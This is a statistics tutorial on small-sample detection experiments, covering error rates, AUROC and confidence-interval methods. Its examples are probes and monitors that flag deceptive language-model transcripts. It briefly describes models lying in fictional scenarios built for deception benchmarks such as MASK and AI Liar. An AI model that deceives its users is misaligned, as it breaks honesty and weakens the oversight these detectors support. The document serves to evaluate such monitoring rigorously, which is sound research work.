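# Statistics and reporting standards for detection experiments with small samples

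## What a detection experiment measures, and what a small sample leaves unknown

A detection experiment tests whether an automatic method, called the detector, can tell unsafe prompts or outputs of an AI system from safe ones. The detector gives each prompt, output or transcript a score, and a higher score means more suspicious. The detector may be another language model that monitors the system, an ordinary text classifier, or an activation probe, which is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). Researchers run the detector on examples they already know to be safe or unsafe and count its errors. Most of the relevant statistics come from medicine, which evaluates diagnostic tests in the same way.

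Lie detection is a typical case. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied what resources an outside auditor needs to audit an AI model. One task was to decide whether a language model's reply to a query was honest or a lie. They trained probes for four large models and gave the simulated auditor between 100 and 3,000 queries per model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for deception in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of their test sets, AI Liar, has only 54 transcripts, an honest and a deceptive version of each of 27 scenarios.

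### Four counts and two error rates

Suppose researchers have trained a probe to detect deception and want to know how good it is. They collect 50 transcripts in which a model deceives its user and 100 in which it is honest. The deceptive transcripts are the positives, because they have the property the probe is meant to detect, and the honest ones are the negatives. The probe scores all 150, and any score above a threshold the researchers set raises an alarm. The probe misses 2 of the deceptive transcripts and raises an alarm on 12 of the honest ones.

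| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (positive) | 48 true positives | 2 false negatives | 50 |
| Honest (negative) | 12 false positives | 88 true negatives | 100 |

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of positives that raise no alarm. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that raise one:

FNR = false negatives / all positives = 2/50 = 4%

FPR = false positives / all negatives = 12/100 = 12%

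The true-positive rate (TPR) is one minus the FNR, here 96%. Medical papers call it sensitivity and machine-learning papers often call it recall. Specificity is one minus the FPR, here 88%.

Each rate uses a single row of the table. If the researchers added 10,000 honest transcripts, they would know the FPR far more precisely, but their estimate of the FNR would still rest on the same 50 deceptive ones. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of 2,000 texts, 300 of which contain the target feature. A classifier that finds 264 of those 300 has a recall of 88%, and the sample size for that figure is 300, because the other 1,700 texts don't affect recall. A large total in the description of a test set can therefore hide a very small number of positives.

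Some familiar summaries combine the rows, so they change with the ratio of positives to negatives. One is accuracy, which for the hypothetical probe is 136 correct answers out of 150, or 91%. Xia, Broadhurst and colleagues (2012) give the standard warning in *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics* that if 5 people in 100 have a disease, a test that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate. The share of alarms that are correct, which is different from the TPR of 96%, also depends on this ratio. It is 48 out of 60 here, or 80%, only because the researchers chose to collect one deceptive transcript for every two honest ones.

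### The ROC curve and AUROC

Both error rates are specific to one threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. Each point on the curve is called an operating point. The hypothetical probe's operating point is a TPR of 96% at an FPR of 12%.

Xia and colleagues' tutorial has a worked example with invented blood glucose readings from ten diseased and ten healthy people. The ROC curve starts with the threshold above the highest reading, where nobody tests positive and the TPR and FPR are both zero. The threshold then drops past one reading at a time. The five highest readings all come from diseased people, so the curve goes straight up to a TPR of 50%. The next reading comes from a healthy person, so the curve moves right to an FPR of 10%. Four more diseased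 people raise the TPR to 90%, and a second healthy person raises the FPR to 20%. One diseased and one healthy person share the next reading, so the curve moves diagonally to a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 30%. The remaining seven readings all come from healthy people, so the curve runs along the top to the corner.

The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. The ten positives and ten negatives in the glucose example form 100 pairs. The diseased person has the higher reading in 93 of them and ties in one, so the AUROC is 0.935. A detector that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUROC of 1, and one that ranks at random has 0.5. If the hypothetical probe has an AUROC of 0.98, about 100 of the 5,000 pairs formed by its 50 positives and 100 negatives are in the wrong order.

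Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC as their main measure because it needs no threshold, and no single threshold would have been comparable across the kinds of probe they tested. But probes with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at a given false-alarm rate. Two of their probes for high-stakes conversations had AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.968 on test data resembling the training data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the first caught 40% of the positives and the second 68%. These detection rates matter more than AUROC to anyone who must run a detector at a low false-alarm rate.

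Small samples also make the curve coarse. In the glucose example, with ten people in each group, the curve moves in steps of ten percentage points. AI Liar has 27 honest transcripts, so a single false alarm means an FPR of 3.7%. Bajwa and Poesio therefore print "n/a" for the TPR at 1% FPR when a test set has fewer than 100 negatives.

### Why the test sets are small

Ordinary, harmless transcripts are easy to collect, but positive examples are hard to get. For deception, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Researchers have found deception hard to elicit because developers train language models to act as honest assistants, so a common workaround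 is to place the model in a fictional scenario where it has a reason to lie.

Some positive examples in deception datasets may not involve real deception. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a guard at a secret facility who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in character and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real and think it may have been writing fiction. They also think it quite possible that the models of late 2025 did not deceive strategically in natural settings. They support these arguments with case studies, but do not estimate how rare good positives are or how hard they are to obtain.

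Expert labels are expensive in other fields too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, observe that specialised benchmarks for language models often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. They cite a collection of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. A language model can label far more cheaply. GPT-4o sorted the 2,984 conversations in one of Bajwa and Poesio's sets into high and low stakes, so results on that set depend on how well it sorted them.

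### Sampling error, confidence intervals and coverage

An observed FNR of 4% describes the 50 transcripts in the sample. The researchers want to know how often the probe would miss deceptive transcripts of this kind in general, and a different 50 would probably have given a different figure. Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the true rate that arises because chance determined which transcripts were in the sample.

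A simulation can show how much the observed FNR varies by chance, because whoever writes it sets the true rate. Suppose the probe's true FNR is 10%. A computer draws 50 positives at random, counts the misses, and repeats this many thousands of times. The average is five misses, but fewer than one run in five gives exactly five. About nine runs in ten give between two and eight misses, an observed FNR of 4% to 16%. About one run in nine gives two misses or fewer, so a probe that misses a tenth of all deceptive transcripts would quite often do as well as the hypothetical probe did, or better.

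Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed from the data. The method for computing it should produce a range that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. The actual share, called coverage, can differ from the stated share.

The same simulation can measure coverage. A crude interval, the observed rate plus or minus five percentage points, contains the true rate of 10% in only about 77% of the simulated runs, which is poor for a 95% interval. Widening the margin to nine points raises the coverage to about 97%, but if the true rate is 30%, the same margin gives only about 84%. Because researchers don't know the true rate, they can't rely on a fixed margin. Better formulas adjust the interval to the number of misses and the number of positives. Bowyer and colleagues checked coverage in 80,000 simulated evaluations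 with between 3 and 100 questions each. The error bars that evaluation papers most often report, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), had coverage well below the stated level at the small sizes.

The confidence interval around an AUROC is usually wider when there are fewer transcripts. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes had an AUROC of 0.818 on the 54 transcripts in AI Liar, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.93. On the 742 transcripts in Roleplaying, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.554, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.60. The AI Liar interval is more than twice as wide, even though a higher AUROC by itself tends to make an interval narrower.

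The 95% for the first interval, 0.70 to 0.93, describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true AUROC over many studies. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, reject reading it as a 95% chance that the true AUROC lies in this particular interval, which either contains the true value or does not. Giving a probability for one particular interval requires an assumption about which values were plausible before the experiment, called a prior distribution.

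A second mistake is to read the interval as a forecast of later results. Xia and colleagues do this when they explain an AUROC of 0.8 with an interval of plus or minus 0.1. They write that if the experiment were repeated 100 times, 95 of the results would lie between 0.7 and 0.9. The true figure is usually lower. Greenland and colleagues calculate that, for two independent studies of equal precision under ideal conditions, the first study's interval contains the second study's estimate 83% of the time. Such mistakes are common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that even people with advanced statistical training read confidence intervals as probability statements about the true value.

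The distinction matters in practice because the 95% holds only if the assumptions behind the interval hold. The hardest to meet is that the examples are a random sample from some population.

### Which population the interval is about

Anglin takes the true value to be the performance a classifier would have on the whole population of texts to which it may be applied. That population would be clear if researchers drew their test transcripts at random from a deployed system's logs. In most deception experiments, however, researchers write scenarios or reuse ones that others wrote, so the interval applies at best to further transcripts produced by the same procedure.

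Another of Bajwa and Poesio's probes performed much better on one such population than on another. Its AUROC was 0.974 on AI Liar (interval 0.93 to 1.00) and 0.706 on Roleplaying (interval 0.67 to 0.74). Both sets test for deception. In AI Liar, the assistant's answer is identical in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the situation in the system prompt makes it deceptive. The probe's training data had the same form. In Roleplaying, the answers themselves differ. Each interval may be sound for its own kind of transcript, but the two do not overlap. Neither is an interval for detecting deception in general, and adding transcripts from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the AUROC on that kind of transcript.

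### What the example leaves open

A short report on the hypothetical probe would give an AUROC of 0.98, an FNR of 4% and an FPR of 12%, on 150 transcripts. A reader also needs to know how wide the intervals around these figures are, with 50 positives and 100 negatives, and how the researchers chose the threshold, but the report would leave out both. The researchers may have fixed the threshold beforehand on other data, or they may have picked it after looking at these same 150 scores, which can make the error rates look better than they are.

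The report also does not say whether the transcripts are independent. They might be 150 separate situations, or a few templates with the names changed. In AI Liar, every transcript shares its scenario with one other. The report does not say how many probes the researchers tried before choosing this one, either. Bajwa and Poesio tested five probes for each behaviour, at a layer selected from 32, and reported all five.

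The estimated FNR also depends on whether the labels are right. If some of the 50 transcripts labeled deceptive are only role-play, or the model believed what it said, they should not count as positives. The estimate is based on two misses, so two wrong labels could affect it as much as all of the probe's misses.

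## Confidence intervals for false-negative and false-positive rates

The hypothetical probe missed 2 of 50 deceptive transcripts, an observed FNR of 4%. Several standard formulas can compute a 95% confidence interval from this count, and with so few misses their results differ. The most common formula gives −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible values. A well-known alternative gives 1.1% to 13.5%. Only the second interval includes 10%, so whether a reader concludes that the probe might miss a tenth of all deceptive transcripts depends on the formula used.

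All the formulas start from the same model. Every deceptive transcript has the same chance p of escaping the probe, and the outcome for one transcript doesn't affect the outcome for another. The number of misses among n positives then follows a binomial distribution:

P(k misses) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and p is the true FNR. The same formulas give an interval for the FPR, with false alarms in place of misses and the number of negatives as n. The model is valid only if the transcripts don't share a template or scenario and the researchers fixed the threshold before they saw these transcripts.

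### The Wald interval

In a large sample the observed rate varies around the true rate roughly as a normal distribution does, with a standard deviation (called the standard error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Because p is unknown, the Wald interval uses the observed rate p̂ in the standard error instead:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

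The usual confidence interval is based on the central limit theorem. For 2 misses in 50, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96/50), or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%.

That substitution causes problems when a sample has few misses by chance. Both the estimate and its standard error are then too small, so the interval is too narrow when the estimate is far below the true rate. If the true FNR were 9.4%, the standard error would be 4.1 points rather than 2.8. An observed rate of 4% would then be only 1.3 standard errors below the true rate, which is not unusual, yet the Wald interval stops at 9.4%.

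The same problem causes the negative lower limit, which appears whenever the observed rate is below 1.96²/(n + 1.96²). For 50 positives, that threshold is 7.1%, or three misses or fewer. Bowyer and colleagues found real examples in a public 20-question test that asks language models to type words using 26 tools, one for each letter. The Wald intervals for GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B either extended outside the range from 0 to 1 or shrank to a single point.

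If the true FNR is again 10% and the sample has 50 positives, the Wald interval contains 10% when the probe misses between 3 and 10 transcripts. Those counts have a combined binomial probability of 88%, which is the interval's exact coverage. In the other 12% of experiments, the interval excludes the true FNR, nearly always because the probe missed two transcripts or fewer and the interval's upper end is below 10%.

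Coverage also jumps as the true FNR changes, because the number of misses must be a whole number. For example, the interval for two misses ends at 9.43%. When the true FNR rises from just below that figure to just above it, this interval no longer contains it, and overall coverage drops from 95% to 86%.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that these jumps persist in samples that most users would consider large. With 100 observations, the coverage of the 95% Wald interval is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. Collecting more data does not reliably improve coverage. At a true rate of 50%, it falls from 95.1% with 17 observations to 91.9% with 40.

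Their most extreme example uses a true rate of 0.5%, a realistic FPR for a detector that runs on heavy traffic. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 observations, then falls to 79.2% at 592. It falls because the upper limit for one false alarm in 592 negatives is just below 0.5%, so the interval excludes the true rate. A detector with that FPR gives exactly one false alarm in about 15% of experiments.

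Textbooks usually permit the Wald interval when the expected numbers of events and non-events are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues proved that such rules are unsafe. Even as the sample grows without limit, coverage at some true rates is no better than 87.5% with a minimum of 5, or 92.6% with a minimum of 10. Researchers also can't check whether the rules are met, because the expected numbers depend on the unknown true rate.

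### The Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals

Edwin Wilson proposed a remedy in 1927. Instead of estimating the standard error once from the data, his method considers each possible true rate p and uses the standard error that p itself would imply. It keeps every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits. With z = 1.96, they are

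[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 misses in 50, the confidence limits for the false-negative rate (FNR) are 1.1% and 13.5%. The upper limit is 13.5% because, at that true FNR, the standard error is 4.8 points and the observed 4% lies 1.96 standard errors below.

The Wilson interval is centred on 7.3% rather than 4% because the formula pulls the centre towards one half. It never extends below 0% or above 100%, but its coverage can be poor when the true rate is very small. After one miss in 50, the lower limit is 0.35%. If the true FNR is just under 0.35%, the interval therefore excludes the true rate whenever the probe misses anything, and coverage drops to about 84%. For a safety claim, this error is less harmful than the opposite one because it makes an excellent detector look slightly worse than it is.

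Alan Agresti and Brent Coull wanted an interval that students could compute by hand. Theirs is a Wald interval built around the centre of the Wilson interval. At 95% confidence, this is nearly the same as adding two misses and two detections to the data and then using the Wald formula. The general version gives 0.3% to 14.2% for the hypothetical probe. It is never narrower than the Wilson interval, and with no misses its lower limit falls below zero, so users have to truncate it at zero.

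### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Both of these methods still use the normal distribution. Clopper and Pearson, in 1934, worked from the binomial distribution directly. Their upper limit is the true rate at which so few misses would be a 2.5% event, and their lower limit is the rate at which so many would be. For the hypothetical probe:

upper limit: the p at which P(2 misses or fewer) = 2.5%, which is 13.7%

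lower limit: the p at which P(2 misses or more) = 2.5%, which is 0.5%

Many authors call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation, but its coverage is usually higher than the stated 95%. The interval misses the true rate when the observed count is unusually high or unusually low, and each of these has a probability of at most 2.5%. Because counts are whole numbers, both probabilities are usually well below that limit. For example, with 50 positives and a true FNR of 4%, coverage is 98.6%.

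### The Jeffreys interval

The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval, calculated by updating a prior distribution with the data. The Jeffreys prior for a proportion is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. After x misses in n positives, the updated distribution is Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution, which is 0.8% to 12.2% for the hypothetical probe.

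The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, but it has good coverage in repeated experiments. Brown and colleagues explain this by comparing it with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which counts the full probability of the observed result in each tail. Counting only half of that probability makes the interval less conservative and gives almost the same limits as the Jeffreys method. The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson one.

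The 95% Jeffreys interval has too low an upper limit when there are no misses. With 50 positives, that limit is 4.9%, but a probe with a true FNR slightly above 4.9% would have no misses in about 8% of experiments, so the limit would fall below the true rate more often than the intended 2.5%. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend using the Clopper–Pearson upper limit when there are no misses, which is 7.1% for 50 positives.

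The table compares the five methods for both of the hypothetical probe's error rates. The last two columns give the exact coverage of each method with 50 positives.

| Method | FNR: 2 misses in 50 | FPR: 12 false alarms in 100 | Coverage if true FNR is 4% | Coverage if true FNR is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −1.4% to 9.4% | 5.6% to 18.4% | 87% | 88% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 7.0% to 19.8% | 95% | 97% |
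| Agresti–Coull | 0.3% to 14.2% | 6.9% to 20.0% | 99% | 97% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 6.4% to 20.0% | 99% | 97% |
| Jeffreys | 0.8% to 12.2% | 6.7% to 19.4% | 99% | 94% |

The methods agree much better on the FPR, where there are 12 events, than on the FNR, where there are 2. For the FNR, the upper limits from the last four methods differ by at most two percentage points, and the Wald interval is the outlier.

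### When the detector misses nothing

If the probe had caught all 50 deceptive transcripts, the observed FNR and the Wald standard error would both be zero, so the interval would run from 0% to 0%.

The bootstrap has the same defect. It draws many new samples of 50 from the observed 50 outcomes, with replacement, computes the FNR in each, and takes the middle 95% of the results. For 2 misses in 50 this gives 0% to 10%. But if none of the original outcomes is a miss, none of the resamples can contain one, and the interval is again a single point at zero, however many resamples are drawn.

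A usable bound follows from the binomial formula in two steps. If the true FNR is p, the probability of no misses in n independent positives is (1 − p)^n. The highest FNR that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a probe detects all 50 of 50 positives, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its false-negative rate (FNR) is 5.8%, so the result does not show at that confidence level that the FNR is below 5%. A probe with a true FNR of exactly 5% would detect all 50 in about 8% of experiments.

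If a detector misses none of n positives, the 95% upper bound p on its false-negative rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, errs on the cautious side. It gives 6% for 50 positives, where the exact bound is 5.8%, and 30% for 10 positives, where the exact bound is 25.9%. The AI Liar test set has 27 deceptive transcripts, so the lowest exact bound it could support is 10.5%.

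These bounds are one-sided, so the full 5% risk of error applies to the upper limit. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% at that end, so its upper limit for no misses in 50 is 7.1% rather than 5.8%. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't interpret either without knowing which kind of bound it is.

### How many positives an FNR claim needs

The same reasoning gives the number of positives that a claim requires. To support "FNR below 5%" with no misses, n must be large enough that 0.95^n is no more than 0.05. The smallest such n is 59. If the probe misses one transcript, the probabilities of zero misses and of one miss must together be no more than 5%:

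0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

This needs 93 positives. The table gives the minimum for three claims, all with a one-sided confidence of 95%.

| Claim | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| FNR below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| FNR below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The observed rate has to be far below the claimed one. Two misses in 124 is an observed FNR of 1.6%, which only just supports a claim of 5%. With two misses in 50, the hypothetical probe's one-sided bound is 12.1%, so its researchers can't claim an FNR below 10%.

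The minimum sample is also a poor plan, because a good detector can easily fail the test. A probe with a true FNR of 1% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 positives, but an 87% chance of missing at most two of 124.

Researchers must choose the sample size in advance. If they start with 59 positives, extend the set to 93 after one miss, and extend it again to 124 after a second, the probe has three chances to pass, even though each step looks valid according to the table. A probe with a true FNR of exactly 5% would pass at some stage in about 9% of experiments, nearly twice the stated risk.

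### Simulations with evaluation data

Exact calculations cover one true rate and one sample size at a time. Two recent simulation studies tested the formulas more broadly, in conditions meant to resemble evaluations of language models.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They then computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each contained the true rate. They compared the Wald, bootstrap, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals with a Bayesian interval that uses a uniform prior. (For 2 misses in 50, the Bayesian interval is 1.2% to 13.5%, almost the same as Wilson's.)

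With independent items, the bootstrap and Wald intervals covered the true value too rarely in small samples. They were also wider than the alternatives at any given level of actual coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated coverage level even with few items, while the Clopper–Pearson interval covered the true value too often. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval.

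The main experiment favours the Bayesian method, though, because the simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. This guarantees correct coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from three other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem lessened as the samples grew.

Averaging over all rates from 0 to 1 is also not very informative for detectors, whose error rates should be close to zero. A more relevant simulation used success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 data sets for each, and the methods behaved much as before. A success rate of 95% corresponds to an FNR of 5%. With that FNR and 30 positives, a detector misses nothing in 21% of experiments. The Wald interval is then a single point at zero, which excludes the true rate, so its coverage can't exceed 79%.

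Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, a Python package that analyses small evaluations. For yes-or-no outcomes, the simulations used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, including the extremes where detectors operate. Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The comparison covered each method's average coverage, its worst coverage in any scenario, and a score that penalises both interval width and error.

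Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion with 15 to 100 items. The package reports no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo also warns strongly against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, because their coverage fell below the stated level in nearly all cases. For paired yes-or-no data, as when two systems answer the same questions, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage even at 100 items. Earlier guides had recommended the bootstrap as a general solution that needs few assumptions. For a single error rate, bootstrapping amounts to drawing from a binomial distribution with the observed rate, so it repeats the Wald interval's mistake of treating the estimated rate as the true rate.

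### Guaranteed coverage or coverage that is right on average

The Clopper–Pearson interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Coverage for the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals averages about 95% over the possible rates, so it falls below 95% at some of them. Statisticians disagree about which standard a 95% interval should meet, and data can't settle the question. Several of them argued the point in comments that the journal printed with Brown and colleagues' paper.

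Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and prefer coverage that is close to 95% on average. They argue that a confidence level already means this in most of modern statistics, because nearly all models are approximations and many methods are valid only in large samples, which makes the real coverage approximate too. In their view, requiring at least 95% coverage in the one case where it can be guaranteed widens the intervals for little gain.

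George Casella replied that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected that Brown and colleagues treated too much coverage as just as bad as too little. They wrote that people would prefer to hire a fortune teller who does better than promised over one who does worse.

Corcoran and Mehta also pointed out that Clopper–Pearson is not the only method that guarantees 95% coverage. The Blyth–Still–Casella method does too, and it uses a computer search to find shorter intervals. In samples of 25, the Jeffreys interval was narrower still, but the average difference was at most 2.5 percentage points, reached at a true rate of 50%. Corcoran and Mehta considered this negligible. Brown and colleagues disagreed, replying that intervals with guaranteed coverage could be 8% to 10% longer than theirs on average.

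For a detector with a low error rate, Corcoran and Mehta have the stronger argument. They found that when the true rate was below 10%, the Blyth–Still–Casella interval was shorter on average than the Wilson interval, so by that comparison guaranteed coverage did not require a longer interval. Even the Clopper–Pearson interval is not much longer in this range. For 2 misses in 50, it is 13.2 percentage points wide, compared with 12.4 for Wilson and 11.4 for Jeffreys, and its upper limit is only 0.2 points above Wilson's.

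The argument that all models are approximate is stronger, and it applies especially to detection experiments. If the transcripts are not independent or some labels are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the error may be much larger than the difference between the two methods. A guaranteed interval is still reasonable for a safety claim, but it can't correct for a poor sample.

### Choosing an interval

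The right method depends on whether the researchers want to describe a detector or promise that it meets a standard. For a description, the Wilson interval is a sound default for both error rates. Agresti and Coull prefer it for statistical practice, Brown and colleagues recommend it or the Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and both simulation studies support it. Brown and colleagues suggest the Agresti–Coull interval for larger samples, but only because it is simpler, which doesn't matter when software does the calculation. The Python library SciPy computes both the Wilson and the Clopper–Pearson intervals. Researchers have no reason to use the Wald or the bootstrap interval for an error rate in a small sample.

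A promise such as "this detector misses fewer than 5% of deceptive transcripts" concerns only the upper limit of the FNR, so the report should give a one-sided 95% upper bound. The Clopper–Pearson method is the right way to compute it, because a bound that is too low would harm the people who rely on the promise. With no misses in n deceptive transcripts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The same applies to a promised ceiling on the FPR. A critic who wants to show that a detector is unreliable needs a one-sided lower bound on its FNR instead.

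The Wilson and Jeffreys methods are less suitable for one-sided bounds. Brown and colleagues note that the errors at the two ends of a two-sided Wilson interval partly cancel, and that a one-sided bound lacks this cancellation. After no misses in 50, the one-sided Wilson bound is 5.1%. If the true FNR is slightly higher than that, the bound is wrong in about 7% of experiments instead of 5%. The unmodified Jeffreys bound is 3.8%, and it can be wrong in about 15% of experiments.

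Researchers should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided report before they see the results, since switching to a one-sided report afterwards always lowers the upper limit. For the hypothetical probe, a two-sided report would read: "FNR 4% (2 of 50; 95% Wilson interval 1.1% to 13.5%) and FPR 12% (12 of 100; 7.0% to 19.8%)." Each interval has its own 5% risk of missing the true rate, so the chance that both are right is about 90%. If the researchers had planned a one-sided report of the FNR instead, they could say only that it is below 12.1%, with 95% confidence.

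## Confidence intervals for AUROC

The hypothetical probe has an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is an average over pairs of transcripts, and each transcript appears in many pairs, so the formulas for error rates do not apply directly. The most common interval runs from 0.952 to 1.008, which includes impossible values, as the Wald interval did. A standard correction gives 0.923 to 0.995.

### AUROC as a count of pairs

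With m positives and n negatives, there are m × n pairs. The number of pairs in the right order, with ties counting as half, is the Mann–Whitney statistic U, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the estimated AUROC:

AUROC = U / (m × n)

For the probe, U is 4,900 and there are 5,000 pairs. Software finds U without comparing every pair. It ranks all 150 scores from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks of the 50 deceptive transcripts, which gives 6,175. It then subtracts 1,275, the lowest possible total for 50 ranks. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that AUROC equals U divided by the number of pairs, and stressed that this holds whatever the shape of the score distributions.

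The 5,000 pairs come from only 150 transcripts, and each deceptive transcript appears in 100 of them, so the pairs are not independent. Treating them as independent gives a binomial standard error of 0.002 and an interval of 0.976 to 0.984, which is too narrow. The two deceptive transcripts that the probe missed could account for all 100 wrong pairs, if each scored below 50 of the honest ones. Another sample of 50 deceptive transcripts might contain no such transcripts, for an AUROC of 1, or four of them, for an AUROC of 0.96, and both values are far outside the interval.

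Hanley and McNeil used a radiologist's ratings of 109 CT images, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, to measure the effect of the overlap between pairs. Pairing each abnormal image with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs, and the estimated area had a standard error of about 3 percentage points. About 100 separate pairs, with no image used twice, would have given the same precision. The overlapping design is still efficient, because the separate pairs would need 200 images.

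### The Hanley–McNeil variance

The variance of an average depends on how its terms vary together. If two pairs have no transcript in common, they are independent and add nothing extra. If they share a transcript, they tend to be right or wrong together. Each pair shares its negative with m − 1 other pairs and its positive with n − 1 others, which leads to

V = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (m × n)

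Here A is the true AUROC. Q1 is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q2 is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. If pairs that share a transcript were independent, Q1 and Q2 would both equal A², and only the first term would remain.

Q1 and Q2 depend on the shape of the score distributions. Hanley and McNeil suggested calculating them as if the scores followed exponential distributions:

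Q1 = A / (2 − A)

Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A)

For the probe, Q1 is 0.9608, Q2 is 0.9701 and A² is 0.9604. The three terms in the brackets are 0.020, 0.019 and 0.960, which sum to 0.999. Dividing by 5,000 gives a variance of 0.00020 and a standard error of 0.0141, seven times what it would be if the pairs were independent. The 5,000 pairs give about as much precision as 98 independent pairs.

Nearly all of this variance comes from the third term, which reflects the choice of deceptive transcripts. Under the exponential assumption, increasing the number of honest transcripts from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the standard error only to 0.0139. Adding 50 deceptive transcripts instead would reduce it to 0.0101.

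Hanley and McNeil chose the exponential assumption for convenience. They compared it with normal and gamma distributions and found that the standard error changed little, though the exponential version was slightly larger for areas above 0.8. The difference is larger for the probe, whose standard error would be 0.0096, about a third lower, if both groups had normally distributed scores with equal spread. Sample size planning has the same problem. Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, explains that the variance depends on two correlation parameters that researchers rarely know before a study, so their projected sample sizes can be badly wrong.

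Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, objected that the exponential assumption gives tight intervals that may not be safe. One alternative avoids assumptions about shape by using the largest variance that any continuous distributions with the same AUROC could produce:

V = A(1 − A) / (size of the smaller class)

This gives the probe a standard error of 0.0198. The variance reaches this maximum when a few positives score below every negative and the rest score above every negative. Cortes and Mohri considered the resulting intervals too loose to be useful and proposed a method that needs only the number of classification errors and the size of each class. Their method gives equal weight to every possible ranking with that many errors.

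But weighting all rankings equally is also an assumption, and it fits a good detector poorly. The hypothetical probe makes 14 errors in 150 transcripts. Under Cortes and Mohri's formula, the average AUROC over all rankings with 14 errors is 0.88, far below the probe's 0.98. Their experiments are also hard to interpret, because in four of the six public data sets the standard deviation they estimated from the scores is larger than the theoretical maximum they list beside it. Researchers who have the scores don't need this method, because they can estimate the variance from them.

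### The DeLong variance

Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published the usual way to do so in 1988. It has four steps:

1. For each positive, calculate the share of negatives that score below it, counting ties as half.
2. For each negative, calculate the share of positives that score above it, again counting ties as half.
3. Calculate the sample variance of each set of shares.
4. Divide each variance by the number of transcripts in its class, and add the two results.

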